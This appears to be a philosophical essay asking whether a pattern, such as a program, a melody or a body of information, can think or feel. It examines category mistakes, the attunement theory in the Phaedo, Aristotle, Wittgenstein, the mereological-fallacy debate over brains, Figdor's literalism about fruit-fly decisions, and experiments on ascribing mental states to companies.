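# Can a pattern think or feel? The subjects of mental predicates and theories of the self as a pattern

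## What the question asks and what a category mistake is

People ordinarily say that a woman thinks, a dog is in pain, or a child remembers its grandmother. Pattern theories of the self, which appear in philosophy and in popular writing about the future of technology, identify the person who thinks and feels with a pattern: a program, a body of information, a bundle of mental events, a character in a life story, or a mathematical structure. Critics object that a pattern is the wrong sort of thing to think or feel, so nobody can be one. Whether the objection works depends on what the theorist means by "pattern", a word with at least three uses, and on what is wrong with a sentence such as "the pattern thinks".

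### A melody, a performance and a violin

Suppose a violinist plays "Greensleeves" in a church hall. Other people have played the same melody elsewhere, and it will still exist after this performance ends. The performance starts at ten past eight, lasts two minutes and never happens again. The violin is a wooden object whose strings move, for those two minutes, in a sequence that follows the melody. Someone might call the melody, the performance or the violin a "pattern".

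The melody is a type, a repeatable form, and the performance is an instance, one particular case of it. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* traces the distinction to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who observed in 1906 that a printed page has about twenty occurrences of "the", although English has only one word "the". He called each occurrence a token or an instance. The violin is a thing organised in a certain way for a while, and it can lose that organisation and take on another. It is neither a type nor an instance. When the violinist moves on to a jig, the performance of "Greensleeves" is over, but the same violin is still there and the melody is unchanged.

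A person who says "I am a pattern" might therefore mean that she is a type, a form that a scanner could record and a machine could run again. She might mean that she is an instance, one particular stream of thoughts between her birth and her death. Or she might mean only that she is an organised thing, matter arranged in the human way, which hardly anyone would dispute. A writer can easily get readers to accept this last reading and then draw conclusions that follow only from a stronger one.

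Of the three, the violin makes the noise in the hall when the violinist plays it. The performance is the making of the noise, and the melody makes none, though people may say that a tune is too loud. The same kind of question arises for mental predicates, the expressions that ascribe thinking, feeling, remembering, wanting or perceiving to something. The subject of a mental predicate is whatever does the thinking or has the feeling, as opposed to the thought or the feeling. Olson (2019), in *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that people rarely ask what this subject is. Philosophers have argued at length over whether programming a computer in the right way could produce thought. But there can be thought only if something thinks, and almost nobody has discussed whether the thinker would be the computer, some part of it or the program.

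Most philosophers would call the melody abstract and the other two concrete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstract Objects* (2001), they agree on the standard examples (numbers are abstract if they exist at all, while rocks, trees and human beings are concrete) but not on how to define the distinction. Philosophers commonly describe abstract objects as having no location in space, causing nothing and never changing. Balaguer's *Platonism in Metaphysics* describes them as non-spatial, non-temporal, non-physical, non-mental and non-causal. "Non-mental" is ambiguous. If it means "not an idea in somebody's mind", it doesn't rule out feeling, since dogs are non-mental in that sense and they feel things. If it means "without any mental life", the definition alone settles that nothing abstract thinks. It is better to leave the word out and ask whether something that has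 no location and causes nothing could think.

The encyclopedia lists scientific theories, fictional characters and the International Monetary Fund among the unclear cases. Philosophers disagree even about melodies. Liebesman cites several who hold that musical works are material objects. If they were right, the theory that a person is like a musical work would not imply that a person is abstract.

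### The central argument

The objection to pattern theories, in its simplest form, runs as follows.

1. I think and feel.
2. No pattern of the relevant sort thinks or feels.
3. If I were that pattern, whatever is true of me would be true of it.
4. So I am not that pattern.

The argument is valid. If I were the pattern, then by step 3 the pattern would think, since I do, but step 2 rules that out. Step 3 applies Leibniz's law, the principle that if *a* and *b* are one and the same thing, *a* cannot have a property that *b* lacks. Depending on the theory, "of the relevant sort" may refer to a type, an instance or an organised thing, and step 2 may be obvious on one reading and doubtful on another.

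Few people reject step 1. Those who do hold that thoughts occur without anyone having them. This view has a serious history, but it is awkward for a pattern theorist, who usually wants to say what *we* are.

Most defenders of pattern theories attack step 2, in one of two ways. Some reply that their pattern is concrete, an event or an organised thing, and that nothing stops such a thing from thinking. Others accept that their pattern is abstract but reply that it thinks through its instances, much as a symphony is loud because a performance of it is loud. This second reply uses derived predication, which means saying something of one thing because it is primarily true of another.

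Almost no one disputes Leibniz's law itself, but people do dispute whether a given pair of sentences shows that one thing has a property another lacks. Suppose a sculptor moulds a lump of clay into a Romanesque statue. The lump does not seem to be Romanesque, so the argument concludes that the statue and the lump are two things in one place. Many philosophers find that conclusion hard to believe, and they look for the fault in the sentence "the lump is not Romanesque". A pattern theorist can look for a similar fault in "the pattern does not think".

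Some people who talk about patterns can comfortably accept the conclusion. They hold that a person *has* a pattern, and perhaps that the pattern's survival is what matters to us about our own survival. The argument concerns identity, so it does not count against a view about what is worth caring about.

### A weak claim and a strong one

Critics who defend step 2 often run together two claims. The weak claim is that nothing abstract can be the subject of a mental predicate. The strong claim is that only living beings, or what behaves like them, can be. (The qualification about behaviour echoes a remark of Ludwig Wittgenstein's about the living human being.)

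The weak claim can be true while the strong one is false. A robot that thinks would be consistent with the weak claim, because it is concrete: it stands in a room, has a weight, and breaks if someone drops it. It is not alive, but a defender of the strong claim may answer that it walks about, avoids fire and complains, and that the claim allows for things that behave like living beings. That answer would not work for a sealed metal box in a cupboard that thinks about prime numbers. The box would still be concrete, but it would neither be alive nor behave like anything that is. The weak claim leaves open whether such a box is possible.

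The strong claim does imply the weak one, because living beings and the things that behave like them are all concrete, since behaving takes time and has effects. But an argument for the weak claim establishes less than some critics want. It may refute the theory that a person is a program considered as a type, but it gives no reason to deny that a computer running the program thinks. It doesn't even rule out that the particular run thinks, since a run is an event with a beginning, an end and many effects. One might doubt that an event can have feelings, just as one might say that the violin makes the sound in a performance of "Greensleeves" and the performance itself does not. But the performance is concrete too, so this doubt needs a separate argument.

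### Ryle's visitor

Critics of pattern theories commonly defend step 2 by arguing that it is a category mistake to say that a pattern thinks. The term comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who explained it in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) with the example of a foreign visitor to Oxford or Cambridge. The visitor sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, and then asks where the University is. He takes the University for another institution like those he has seen, when it is "the way in which all that he has already seen is organized". A child makes the same mistake if he watches the battalions, batteries and squadrons of a division march past and then asks when the division will appear.

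The division in Ryle's example marches, which an arrangement cannot do, so the division must be the soldiers arranged in a certain way. But his formula for the University, taken literally, makes it the arrangement itself. Universities own buildings and dismiss professors, and a way of organising things can do neither. It seems more charitable to read him as meaning the colleges and the rest, organised in that way. Either way, the best-known illustration of a category mistake already contained the ambiguity in "pattern" between an arrangement and the things arranged.

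Ryle's target was the doctrine, which he blamed chiefly on Descartes, that a human being is a body with a mind harnessed to it, each with its own history of causes and effects. He thought this doctrine repeated the visitor's error by counting the mind as a further item next to the body. One of his tests was whether two expressions can sensibly appear in the same list. A shopper can report buying a left-hand glove and a right-hand glove, but not a left-hand glove, a right-hand glove and a pair of gloves. Ryle accepted that mental processes occur, and gave doing long division and making a joke as examples.

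The complaint that patterns cannot think is about attaching a predicate to the wrong kind of subject, which differs from the mistake Ryle's Oxford visitor makes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* describes an earlier idea of Ryle's that is closer to the complaint. "Saturday is in bed" is absurd and "Gilbert Ryle is in bed" is not, and Ryle took this to show that Saturday and Ryle belong to different categories. By the same test, "the melody is in pain" puts the melody in a different category from the violinist. Later writers have mostly discussed sentences of this sort rather than the Oxford example. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Category Mistakes*, the leading book on the subject, even counts the Oxford example as a borderline case.

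No one has a good definition of "category mistake". Dictionaries define it as assigning to a thing a quality that can properly belong only to things of another category, which is too broad. Oddness belongs only to odd numbers, so the definition would count "two is odd" as a category mistake, when it is an ordinary falsehood. Philosophers therefore start from examples and ask what is wrong with them.

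### What is wrong with "the number seven is sad"?

The sentence "the number seven is sad" is plainly defective, but people's reactions to its negation, "the number seven is not sad", conflict. Someone asked whether seven is sad will probably answer "no, of course not" and think that answer true. But when nobody has asked, the negation sounds nearly as strange as the original, and the encyclopedia entry treats a parallel negation, "the number two isn't green", and its positive form as equally odd. A satisfactory account should explain both reactions.

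Ofra Magidor's *Category Mistakes* (2013) examines the rival accounts in turn. The linguist Noam Chomsky proposed in 1965 that category mistakes are ungrammatical. On his theory, nouns carry features such as "animate" and "abstract", and a verb or adjective can take only subjects with the right features. "Sad" would require an animate subject, so "The number seven is sad" and its negation would both be as ill-formed as "the ran this". But "John dreamt that the number seven is sad" is good English, unlike "John dreamt that the ran this". The theory also has difficulty with context. "The thing I am thinking about is sad" is fine if I am thinking about my dog but absurd if I am thinking about seven, and the grammar of a sentence cannot depend on what I happen to be thinking about.

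For much of the twentieth century, the orthodox view in philosophy was that category mistakes are grammatical but meaningless. The view appealed to philosophers partly as a way to dispose of puzzles. Bertrand Russell had blocked certain paradoxes in logic by ruling that the sentences that generate them are meaningless, and Ryle hoped to dissolve many other puzzles in the same way. W. V. Quine disagreed and called the view "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". On the orthodox view, the negation of a category mistake is meaningless too, since adding "not" to nonsense gives more nonsense. A defender can say that someone who answers "no, of course not" is rejecting the question, somewhat as one says "Jill is not happy, she is elated" to reject a choice of word.

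The problem about context applies here too, because what a sentence means does not vary with my thoughts either. Another problem is how meanings combine. A theory of meaning typically assigns an object to a name, and a function from objects to truth values to a predicate such as "is sad". The sentence then means that the function gives the value *true* for that object. If the object is seven, the theory gives "seven is sad" a meaning. To prevent this, the theorist needs a rule that excludes all category mistakes but no acceptable sentences, and such a rule is hard to find.

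A more cautious view is that the sentence "Seven is sad" has a meaning but is neither true nor false. Its negation then has no truth value either. Timothy Williamson argues against this view from two principles that seem beyond dispute: the proposition that seven is sad is true if and only if seven is sad, and false if and only if seven is not sad. Suppose the proposition is neither. Since it is not true, seven is not sad. Since it is not false, it is not the case that seven is not sad, which is a contradiction. Defenders of the view can reject one of the two principles, and some think the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") forces us to do so anyway, but that is a lot to give up just to account for category mistakes.

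Magidor's own account rests on presupposition. "George stopped smoking" and "George has not stopped smoking" both take for granted that George used to smoke, so both sound wrong to people who know that he never did. If "is sad" likewise takes for granted that its subject has moods, then "seven is sad" and "seven is not sad" sound wrong for the same reason. The account also fits conditionals. "If numbers have moods, then seven is sad" is peculiar but lacks the special absurdity of "seven is sad", just as "if George used to smoke, then he has stopped" is acceptable to someone who doesn't know whether he ever smoked.

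Theorists of presupposition disagree about whether a sentence has a truth value when its presupposition fails. Some say it has none, which raises Williamson's difficulty again. In Magidor's version it does have one: "seven is sad" is false and its negation is true, though neither is appropriate in ordinary conversation. This explains the two reactions to the negation well. But presuppositions also fail in many ordinary ways, as in the George example, and the account does not easily explain why category mistakes feel like a separate class.

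The simplest view is that "seven is sad" is false, its negation is true, and both sound odd because they are too obvious to be worth saying. The philosopher Paul Grice held that speakers expect one another to be truthful and informative, and trivial falsehoods and truths violate that expectation. But "two plus two is five" is also trivially false, and nobody is tempted to call it meaningless.

| Account | "The number seven is sad" | "The number seven is not sad" |
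|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical | ill-formed | ill-formed |
| Meaningless | no meaning | no meaning |
| Meaningful without a truth value | neither true nor false | neither true nor false |
| Failed presupposition, in Magidor's version | false, and unfit for use | true, and unfit for use |
| Plainly false | false | true |

### What hangs on the choice

If "the program thinks" is a category mistake and category mistakes are meaningless, then a pattern theorist who says it has made no claim, true or false, and no discovery could make the sentence true. If category mistakes are false instead, he has made a claim, and metaphysical arguments or scientific evidence could count for or against it. Someone might show that the thing he calls a program is concrete after all, or discover that systems of some kind have moods. It is hard to imagine how laboratory work could bear on such a claim about the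 number seven, but seven is an extreme case.

Two examples in the encyclopedia entry favour leaving the matter open. In one, a mathematician explains that polynomials, as well as numbers, can be prime, and adds that this polynomial is prime. In the other, a philosopher of perception explains that after-images have colours and that this one is green. Neither explanation sounds absurd, even to someone who had supposed that only numbers are prime and only physical objects are green. Magidor concludes that "green" presupposes only that the thing has a colour, not that it belongs to a broad type such as concrete objects. If "sad" works in the same way, it presupposes that its subject has moods, and a speaker who said "programs have moods as well, and this one is sad" would be intelligible, though not necessarily right.

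The meaninglessness view undermines the critic's own argument, even though it seems to offer the critic the most support. Step 2 is the claim that no such pattern thinks. If "the pattern thinks" has no meaning, then neither does "the pattern does not think", and an argument with a meaningless premise proves nothing. A similar problem arises if the sentence is meaningful but lacks a truth value. Philosophers have raised this objection to the argument about the statue and the lump, since "the lump is not Romanesque" is arguably a category mistake.

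The critic can repair the argument by making it about sentences. Step 2 becomes the claim that "the pattern thinks" is not true. If the sentence is a category mistake, this claim holds on every row of the table, because a sentence that is ungrammatical, meaningless, without a truth value or false is not true. Step 3 becomes the principle that if "I" and "the pattern" stand for the same thing, and "thinks" means the same after both, then "I think" and "the pattern thinks" are either both true or both not true. "I think" is true when I use it, so "I" and "the pattern" do not stand for the same thing. This argument requires only that "the pattern thinks" is not true, so the critic does not have to settle whether it is meaningless.

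The critic can't conclude that "the pattern thinks" is not true just because it sounds absurd. Someone who believes that the statue and the lump are one thing can say that "the lump is Romanesque" is true but sounds wrong, and that people mistake sounding wrong for being untrue. A pattern theorist can say the same about "the pattern thinks". How a sentence sounds also depends on what people assume. "The priest is pregnant" sounds absurd to people who assume that all priests are men, but not to people who know of churches that ordain women. If everyone assumed that programs have feelings, "the program is sad" would sound normal without any change in the programs.

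So the reason for step 2 has to come from what the pattern is like. Sadness comes and goes, and it affects what a person does. The number seven never changes and has no effects, so it cannot be sad. The same holds for a melody, or for a program considered as a type. This is a good reason for the weak claim, though it assumes that mental states come and go and have effects, which an opponent could question. It doesn't apply to the performance or the violin, since each begins, ends and has effects. Anyone who wants to deny that concrete things like these can think needs a different reason.

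## The human being, the soul and the brain

The strong claim comes out of a long argument about what does a human being's thinking. Plato said it was the soul and many neuroscientists say it is the brain, while critics from Aristotle to the present have answered that it is the human being. One ancient theory treats the soul itself as a kind of pattern, an arrangement of the body.

### The tuning of a lyre

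Plato's *Phaedo*, which Harold North Fowler translated in 1914, describes the last day of Socrates' life. Socrates has argued that the soul resembles what is invisible, divine and unchanging, and so probably outlasts the body. His friend Simmias replies that a lyre's attunement (Fowler's word is "harmony") is also invisible and beautiful, while its wood and strings are earthy and perishable. By Socrates' reasoning, the attunement should survive when someone smashes the lyre, but it perishes first, and the wood takes years to rot. Simmias suggests that heat, cold, moisture and dryness hold the body in tension, and that the soul is their attunement. On this view, when illness makes the body too slack or too tense, the soul perishes long before the corpse does.

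"Attunement" is ambiguous in much the same way as "pattern". It could mean a set of ratios that any lyre might share, the condition of one lyre this evening, or the lyre itself when it is in tune. Iwata (2020), in *The Attunement Theory of the Soul in the Phaedo*, argues that for Simmias the soul is nothing over and above the body in a certain state. That would explain why Simmias doesn't protest when Socrates calls an attunement a composite thing. Iwata thinks the theory was a popular opinion among educated people with materialist leanings. Scholars often credit it to the Pythagoreans, but the Pythagoreans believed that souls survive death and pass into new bodies, which an attunement can't do.

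Socrates first appeals to a doctrine that Simmias already accepts, that learning is recollecting what the soul knew before birth. A lyre has no attunement before it has strings, so a soul that existed before its body is not an attunement. Simmias concedes at once, though a reader who doubts that souls exist before birth has no reason to. Socrates then argues that a wicked soul seems to be in discord but is as much a soul as a good one. If a soul simply is an attunement, it is hard to see how it could contain discord. Simmias might have answered that an instrument can be well enough in tune to play and still be slightly out of tune.

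The last objection bears most directly on patterns because it is about causes. Socrates argues that when a thirsty man refuses to drink, his soul opposes his body, whereas an attunement only follows what the strings do. If the attunement is a set of ratios, he is right, since ratios can't stop anyone from drinking. But if Iwata reads Simmias correctly, the attunement is the body in good order, and one part of an orderly body can restrain another.

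In *On the Soul*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle adds other objections. He doubts that an attunement could start a movement, and he points out that flesh and bone mix the elements in different ratios, so a body would have many souls if the soul were an attunement. He calls the theory that the soul is a self-moving number "by far the most unreasonable" of those he reviews. He argues that no one can imagine a unit moving, because it has no parts and no internal differences, which is close to an argument for the weak claim.

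### The man does it with his soul

Aristotle makes his most influential remark on the subject (408b in the standard numbering) almost in passing, while asking whether the soul moves. People say that the soul is angry, afraid or thinking, and these all look like movements. He replies that saying the soul is angry is as inexact as saying that it weaves webs or builds houses. It is better to say that the man pities, learns or thinks, and that he does so with his soul.

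For Aristotle, the soul is the form of a living body, though the word "with" may mislead a modern reader into picturing it as a tool, like a loom. He says we need not ask whether soul and body are one thing, just as we need not ask whether a piece of wax and the shape a stamp has given it are one. If an eye were an animal, sight would be its soul, and an eye that has lost its sight is an eye only in name, like the eye of a statue. A living thing still has its soul during sleep, much as a person still has knowledge when she isn't using it. Richard Sorabji, in *Body and Soul in Aristotle*, suggests that the soul may simply be a set of capacities for nutrition, perception, imagination, thought and voluntary movement.

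On this reading, the remark at 408b is about the body's organisation. An axe cuts because it is sharp, but its sharpness doesn't cut. Similarly, a woman thinks because her body has a certain form, but the form doesn't think. So Aristotle held that organisation makes a body a living human being, but denied that the organisation thinks. A pattern theorist who means only that a person is an organised thing need not disagree with him.

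Aristotle is less sweeping than some who quote him. He makes an exception for the intellect, which "seems to be an independent substance", although he adds that thinking and loving belong to whatever has the intellect, not to the intellect. He also says only that one way of talking is better than another, whereas his modern followers maintain that the worse way makes no sense.

### A stone, a fly and a number

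That stronger conclusion owes more to Ludwig Wittgenstein. In section 281 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), an imagined critic asks whether he is claiming that there is no pain without pain-behaviour. Wittgenstein answers that people can say a thing has sensations, sees or is blind, hears or is deaf, or is conscious or unconscious only if it is a living human being or "resembles (behaves like)" one. A later section extends the remark to thinking, and adds that people also say that dolls and spirits think.

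Followers of Wittgenstein explain this by distinguishing a symptom of pain from a criterion for it. A certain blood reading may be a symptom. A doctor learns from experience that it goes with pain, which she can do only because she can already tell when patients are in pain. Groaning, wincing and nursing the sore place are criteria, because a child who doesn't know that such behaviour counts in favour of "he is in pain" hasn't yet learned what "pain" means. Criteria can mislead, since people sometimes fake pain or hide it, but without any criteria the word would have no use.

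Wittgenstein asks his reader to look at a stone and imagine it having sensations. He wonders how anyone could even get the idea, and writes that one might as well ascribe a sensation to a number. When he considers a wriggling fly, the difficulty vanishes, and it makes sense to ascribe pain. He applies the same thought to parts of the body. When a man has a pain in his hand, it is the man who complains, not the hand, and people comfort him and look into his face.

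The comparison of the stone with the number suggests that both fail to be subjects of pain in the same way, which is doubtful. A stone does nothing that could express pain, but it has a location, can change and might start to wriggle in a fairy tale. The number seven could not wriggle even in a fairy tale, unless the author first turned it into a creature with that name. Wittgenstein's reason applies to both, which is why it yields the strong claim, but the number would be excluded even if his whole account of criteria were mistaken.

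Paralysed people seem to be an obvious counterexample to Wittgenstein's rule. Peter Hacker's chapter *Only of a Human Being and What Behaves like a Human Being …* (2024) argues that the rule requires only that pain-behaviour be logically possible. It must make sense to describe the creature as behaving in that way, whether or not it can do so now. Wittgenstein can't mean that there is no pain without pain-behaviour, since people keep pain to themselves. Nor can he mean that there is no pain where pain-behaviour is physically impossible, since a patient whom surgeons have paralysed with curare may feel the knife. She meets the logical requirement because everyone knows what it would be for her to scream.

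### The mereological fallacy

Hacker and the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett used these remarks to criticise brain science in their 2003 book, *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists some of their targets: Francis Crick writes that the brain believes things, Colin Blakemore that it knows things, and Antonio Damasio that it makes decisions. *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (Bennett and Hacker 2006) describes this as Descartes' picture with the brain in place of the immaterial mind. Bennett and Hacker call the error the mereological fallacy, from the Greek for "part", because it ascribes to a part of an animal what makes sense only of the whole. Anthony Kenny had already written about a "homunculus fallacy" in 1971, and George Henry Lewes maintained in 1877 that the man thinks, and not his brain.

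Éloïse Boisseau's *The Metonymical Trap* (2025) takes "the brain constructs hypotheses" as a standard example. A woman who finds the street wet one morning might say that it must have rained in the night, then look at the roofs, find them dry, and decide that a cleaning lorry has been past. This behaviour entitles others to say that she constructed a hypothesis and dropped it. She couldn't have done so without a great deal happening in her brain, but her brain didn't look at the roofs or change its mind. A neuroscientist who writes that her brain constructed the hypothesis has not discovered a second thinker inside her head. According to Bennett and Hacker, his claim is senseless rather than false, because nobody has laid down what it would be for a brain to construct a hypothesis.

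They treat talk of information in the brain in the same way, which matters to theories that a person is a body of information. The biologist J. Z. Young wrote that brains contain knowledge just as books do. But a book contains information because it has sentences, and a person possesses information when she can use it to answer questions and to act. A brain contains no sentences and doesn't answer questions. Scientists can derive information from a brain, as they can derive a tree's age from its rings, but the rings are not a written record of that age.

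Critics have often misunderstood the charge. Smit and Hacker (2014), in *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, concede that "the brain decides" isn't strictly a fallacy, since a fallacy is a bad argument and this is not an argument. It misapplies a predicate, which leads people into bad arguments. The charge also doesn't assume that terms for wholes can never apply to their parts. Bennett and Hacker point out that a leg can hurt and a head can itch, though a clock keeps time and its gearwheels don't. They also don't object to research on how the brain makes sight possible. According to Trigg and Kalish (2011), in *Explaining How the Mind Works*, such research can discover what must go on in a creature for it to think, but not what thinking is.

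Trigg and Kalish also object to the other view, that a person is essentially a thing that can think. On that view, if thinking is information processing and brains process information, then a person might be a brain. But persons make promises, get married and break the law, and brains do none of these things. The same objection applies to a pattern theorist who reasons from "thinking is information processing" to "a person is a pattern of information", because patterns of information don't do these things either.

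### Does the argument need parts?

Searle objected that the brain is part of a person's body, not part of the person. Bennett and Hacker thought this irrelevant and replied with an analogy. When the United Kingdom belonged to the European Union, London was part of the United Kingdom but did not itself belong to the Union. They argued that Jack's brain is likewise part of Jack, whatever one says about its relation to the person. In *The philosophical–anthropological foundations of Bennett and Hacker's critique of neuroscience* (2016), Jasper van Buuren accepts their criticism of neuroscience but denies that the brain is literally part of the human being. In *Do Brains Think?*, Christopher Humphries regards "the brain thinks" as an ordinary category mistake that anyone can recognise without appealing to Wittgenstein.

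If they are right, "mereological" is just a label, and the argument depends on the point about criteria. This makes it a greater threat to pattern theories. A pattern isn't part of an animal in the way a brain or a leg is, so a pattern theorist could dismiss a complaint about parts and wholes, but he would still have to explain what in a pattern's conduct could count as its being in pain.

Brain organoids are small clusters of neural tissue that scientists grow from stem cells, and some ethicists worry that larger ones may become conscious. In 2025 Owen, Hight and Hudetz applied the mereological fallacy to this worry. But an organoid in a dish was never part of an animal, so no one could have wrongly transferred a predicate to it from the whole. The charge can still undermine one argument for the worry: brains are conscious, organoids are like brains, so organoids may be conscious. If only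 the whole animal was ever conscious, the first premise is false. That removes a reason for thinking organoids conscious, but it doesn't show that they aren't. To show that, a critic would have to rely on the strong claim itself, because an organoid's cells are alive but it does nothing that resembles the behaviour of an animal.

### Evidence for pain and pain itself

John Searle holds that consciousness is a feature of the brain, caused by processes in the neurons. He thinks Bennett and Hacker's argument rests on a subtler version of a mistake behaviourists once made. Behaviourists confused a mental state with the evidence for it. Bennett and Hacker, in his view, are "confusing the rules for using the words with the ontology". The rules for using the word "pain" mention groans, but it doesn't follow that a pain has anything to do with groaning.

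Humphries thinks that the charge is mistaken, and on the main point he seems right. Bennett and Hacker hold that pain does not consist in pain-behaviour, and that an animal can have either without the other. Humphries adds that Searle's demand for brain processes *sufficient* for consciousness begs the question, since anyone who grants that there are such processes has already accepted most of what is needed to reduce mental predicates to neurological ones.

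Yet part of Searle's objection survives this defence. If pain is distinct from its expression, something that could never express pain might still be able to have it. Bennett and Hacker answer that the link with behaviour gives the word "pain" its sense. But people can learn a word from some cases and then apply it to others. Children learn "hot" by touching things like stoves and bathwater or being warned not to, but the centre of the sun is also hot, though nobody could touch it. A follower of Wittgenstein may fairly reply that physicists have extended the word and given it new criteria, but then neuroscientists could do the same for "conscious".

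Bennett and Hacker write that we could agree to call a brain conscious whenever it is in the state that goes with the person's being conscious. But this use would depend on the ordinary one, and they can't see what would recommend it. Here they are objecting that extending the word to brains would be pointless, which is much milder than calling it nonsense.

Searle also explains how the brain could be what thinks even though people say that *they* think. He holds that a man is conscious because his brain is, just as he weighs 160 pounds because his body does. This is derived predication, with the brain as the primary subject of consciousness. Bennett and Hacker reply that if Searle were really a brain in a body, he would weigh three pounds and stand seven inches tall, and he wouldn't have a brain, because brains don't have brains. Their reply shows that a theory of derived predication needs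 to explain which predicates belong to the thing itself and which are derived from something else. But it doesn't refute Searle, who can say that weight is one of the derived ones.

### Half-believing brains

Daniel Dennett agreed that it would be wrong to ascribe full-blown belief or pain to part of a brain, but he thought it acceptable and useful to ascribe a weaker form. Just as a small girl can "sort of believe" that her father is a doctor before she has much idea of what doctors do, part of a man's brain can sort of believe that there is an open door a few feet ahead. Scientists who talk this way can break an intelligent system into slightly less intelligent parts, then break those down in turn until they reach parts that need no intelligence.

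Bennett and Hacker accept the example of the girl but reject its extension to parts of the brain. She says "Daddy is a doctor", and when someone asks where the doctor is, she points to his office. If she sees the cat run under the sofa, she goes to look for it. She therefore meets some of the criteria for belief, whereas a patch of cortex meets none. They add that brains resemble oceans at least as closely as brain processes resemble believing, since brains and oceans are both grey and wrinkled and have currents running through them. This misses Dennett's point, because he meant a likeness in what the processes do, and greyness is irrelevant to that.

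Their argument is stronger when they ask what such talk explains. Saying that the hippocampus "sort of remembers" adds little to the discovery that people with damage to the hippocampus can't form certain memories. The hardest case for them is patients who have had the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain cut. Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues showed one such patient a snow scene on the left of his visual field, which feeds the right half of the brain, and a chicken's claw on the right. When asked to choose matching pictures, he pointed to a shovel with his left hand and to a chicken with his right. He then explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

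Researchers say that the left half of his brain, which controls speech, didn't know what the right half had seen. Bennett and Hacker think this merely redescribes the case and hides the lack of an explanation. They may be right that an explanation is missing. But the case is also a problem for the rule that only the whole man sees and knows, because his left hand behaves as if he saw the snow and his speech as if he did not. Anyone who insists on a single subject has to say that he both knew and didn't know. It isn't obvious that this makes better sense than Dennett's way of talking, and there is plenty of behaviour to use as evidence here, unlike with the hippocampus.

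### A fruit fly makes up its mind

Carrie Figdor's *Pieces of Mind* (2018) goes further than Dennett. On her view, which she calls literalism, biologists who write that flies decide or that neurons anticipate a reward are using these verbs in the same literal sense as they do for people, and what they write can be true. Part of her case is that the same mathematical models fit people and these other things.

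One such model, the drift-diffusion model, describes quick choices between two options. Suppose a woman must say whether a cloud of dots on a screen is moving left or right. In the model she has a running total of evidence, *x*, which starts at zero. At each moment the total changes by a fixed amount and some random noise:

*x*(next) = *x*(now) + *v* + noise

The drift *v* is large when the dots clearly move together and small when most of them move at random. She answers "right" if *x* climbs to an upper limit *a* and "left" if it falls to −*a*. Her response time is the number of steps *x* takes to reach either limit.

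Suppose the dots are moving right, so that *v* is positive, and let *s* be the standard deviation of the noise at each step. The chance of a correct answer is then approximately 1/(1 + e^(−2*va*/*s*²)), and the average number of steps is approximately (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*va*/*s*²). With *s* = 1, *a* = 10 and *v* = 0.1, she is right about 88% of the time and takes about 76 steps. If a harder display halves *v*, she is right about 73% of the time and takes about 92 steps. If she is then more cautious and doubles *a*, she is right about 88% of the time again but takes about 305 steps. So a single equation predicts that hard choices are slower and less accurate, and that more caution makes choices more accurate but slower.

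Fruit flies show a similar profile. In 2014 DasGupta, Ferreira and Miesenböck reported training flies to avoid an odour at one strength and then letting them choose between that strength and another. The flies took longer and made more mistakes when the two strengths were close. Flies with mutations in the FoxP gene took longer still, especially over difficult choices. Figdor concludes that "the fly decides" is literally true, and that biologists have discovered that flies make decisions.

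The model can't settle the matter alone, because it also fits things that don't decide. Physicists use equations of this form for specks drifting in a fluid. The equation perfectly describes a speck in a narrow tube with a slight current and a detector at each end, but the speck doesn't decide anything. A literalist can answer that nobody proposes to call the speck a decider, and that a shared model is evidence only where biology already gives some reason to compare the cases. But then much of the support that seemed to come from the equation comes from the biological comparison. A critic may add that the model leaves out the woman's reasons. She can explain her answer or take it back, and the two sides dispute whether such abilities are part of deciding or extras that humans bring to it.

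Wittgenstein himself used a fly as an example of something that can intelligibly be said to feel pain, so the fly is no counterexample to his view. Neurons are the real test, because flies turn, hesitate and walk off, while a neuron's behaviour resembles an animal's only in the terms of the model. Figdor's chapter *The Nonsense View* also argues that neuroscientists who know of Bennett and Hacker's criticism don't accept it, and that the criticism fails by Bennett and Hacker's own standards. If the practice of competent users determines a word's correct use, and neuroscientists have written for decades that neurons anticipate and decide, it is hard to see on whose authority that use is incorrect.

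### What people say about companies

In "Philosophy as Naïve Anthropology", his reply to the two critics, Dennett complained that they were making claims about how people talk without investigating it. Philosophers have since begun to investigate, often by asking people about companies, which are neither human beings nor parts of human beings.

Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz published the best-known experiments in 2008. They gave people sentences about an invented firm, Acme Corp., and asked how natural each one sounded on a seven-point scale. Sentences in which Acme *intends* to release a new product, *believes* that its profits will rise or *wants* to change its image sounded natural. Sentences in which it is feeling excruciating pain or experiencing great joy sounded odd. People also found it much more natural to say that a company is upset about a court ruling than to say that it is *feeling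 upset*. Knobe and Prinz inferred that people treat experience differently from other mental states. They argued that people will attribute intentions to anything that works in the right way, but that whether they attribute feelings to a thing depends on what it is made of.

Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery challenged the inference in 2009. Companies and people differ in behavior and function as well as in what they are made of, so a difference in ratings can't show which of these matters. A better test compares a person with something that behaves the same way. In a 2010 study, they described a simple robot that picks out a red box when told to and moves away from an object that gives it an electric shock. People without philosophical training tended to say that the robot saw red but to deny that it felt pain, while people with such training tended to deny both. Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian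 found that participants in Hong Kong were more willing than those in the United States to ascribe experiences to groups. They concluded that the intuition against collective feeling depends partly on culture.

A critic who follows Bennett and Hacker might dismiss all this on the grounds that a rule of language is a standard of correctness, and a poll can't show that a common mistake is correct. The ratings also measure how a sentence sounds, which depends on what people find plausible, surprising or in need of context. For example, "feeling upset" left people wondering what the feeling was about. And when people accept that Acme intends to release a product, they may mean only that its directors intend to. Acme would then be the subject of the sentence, but the directors would have the intention.

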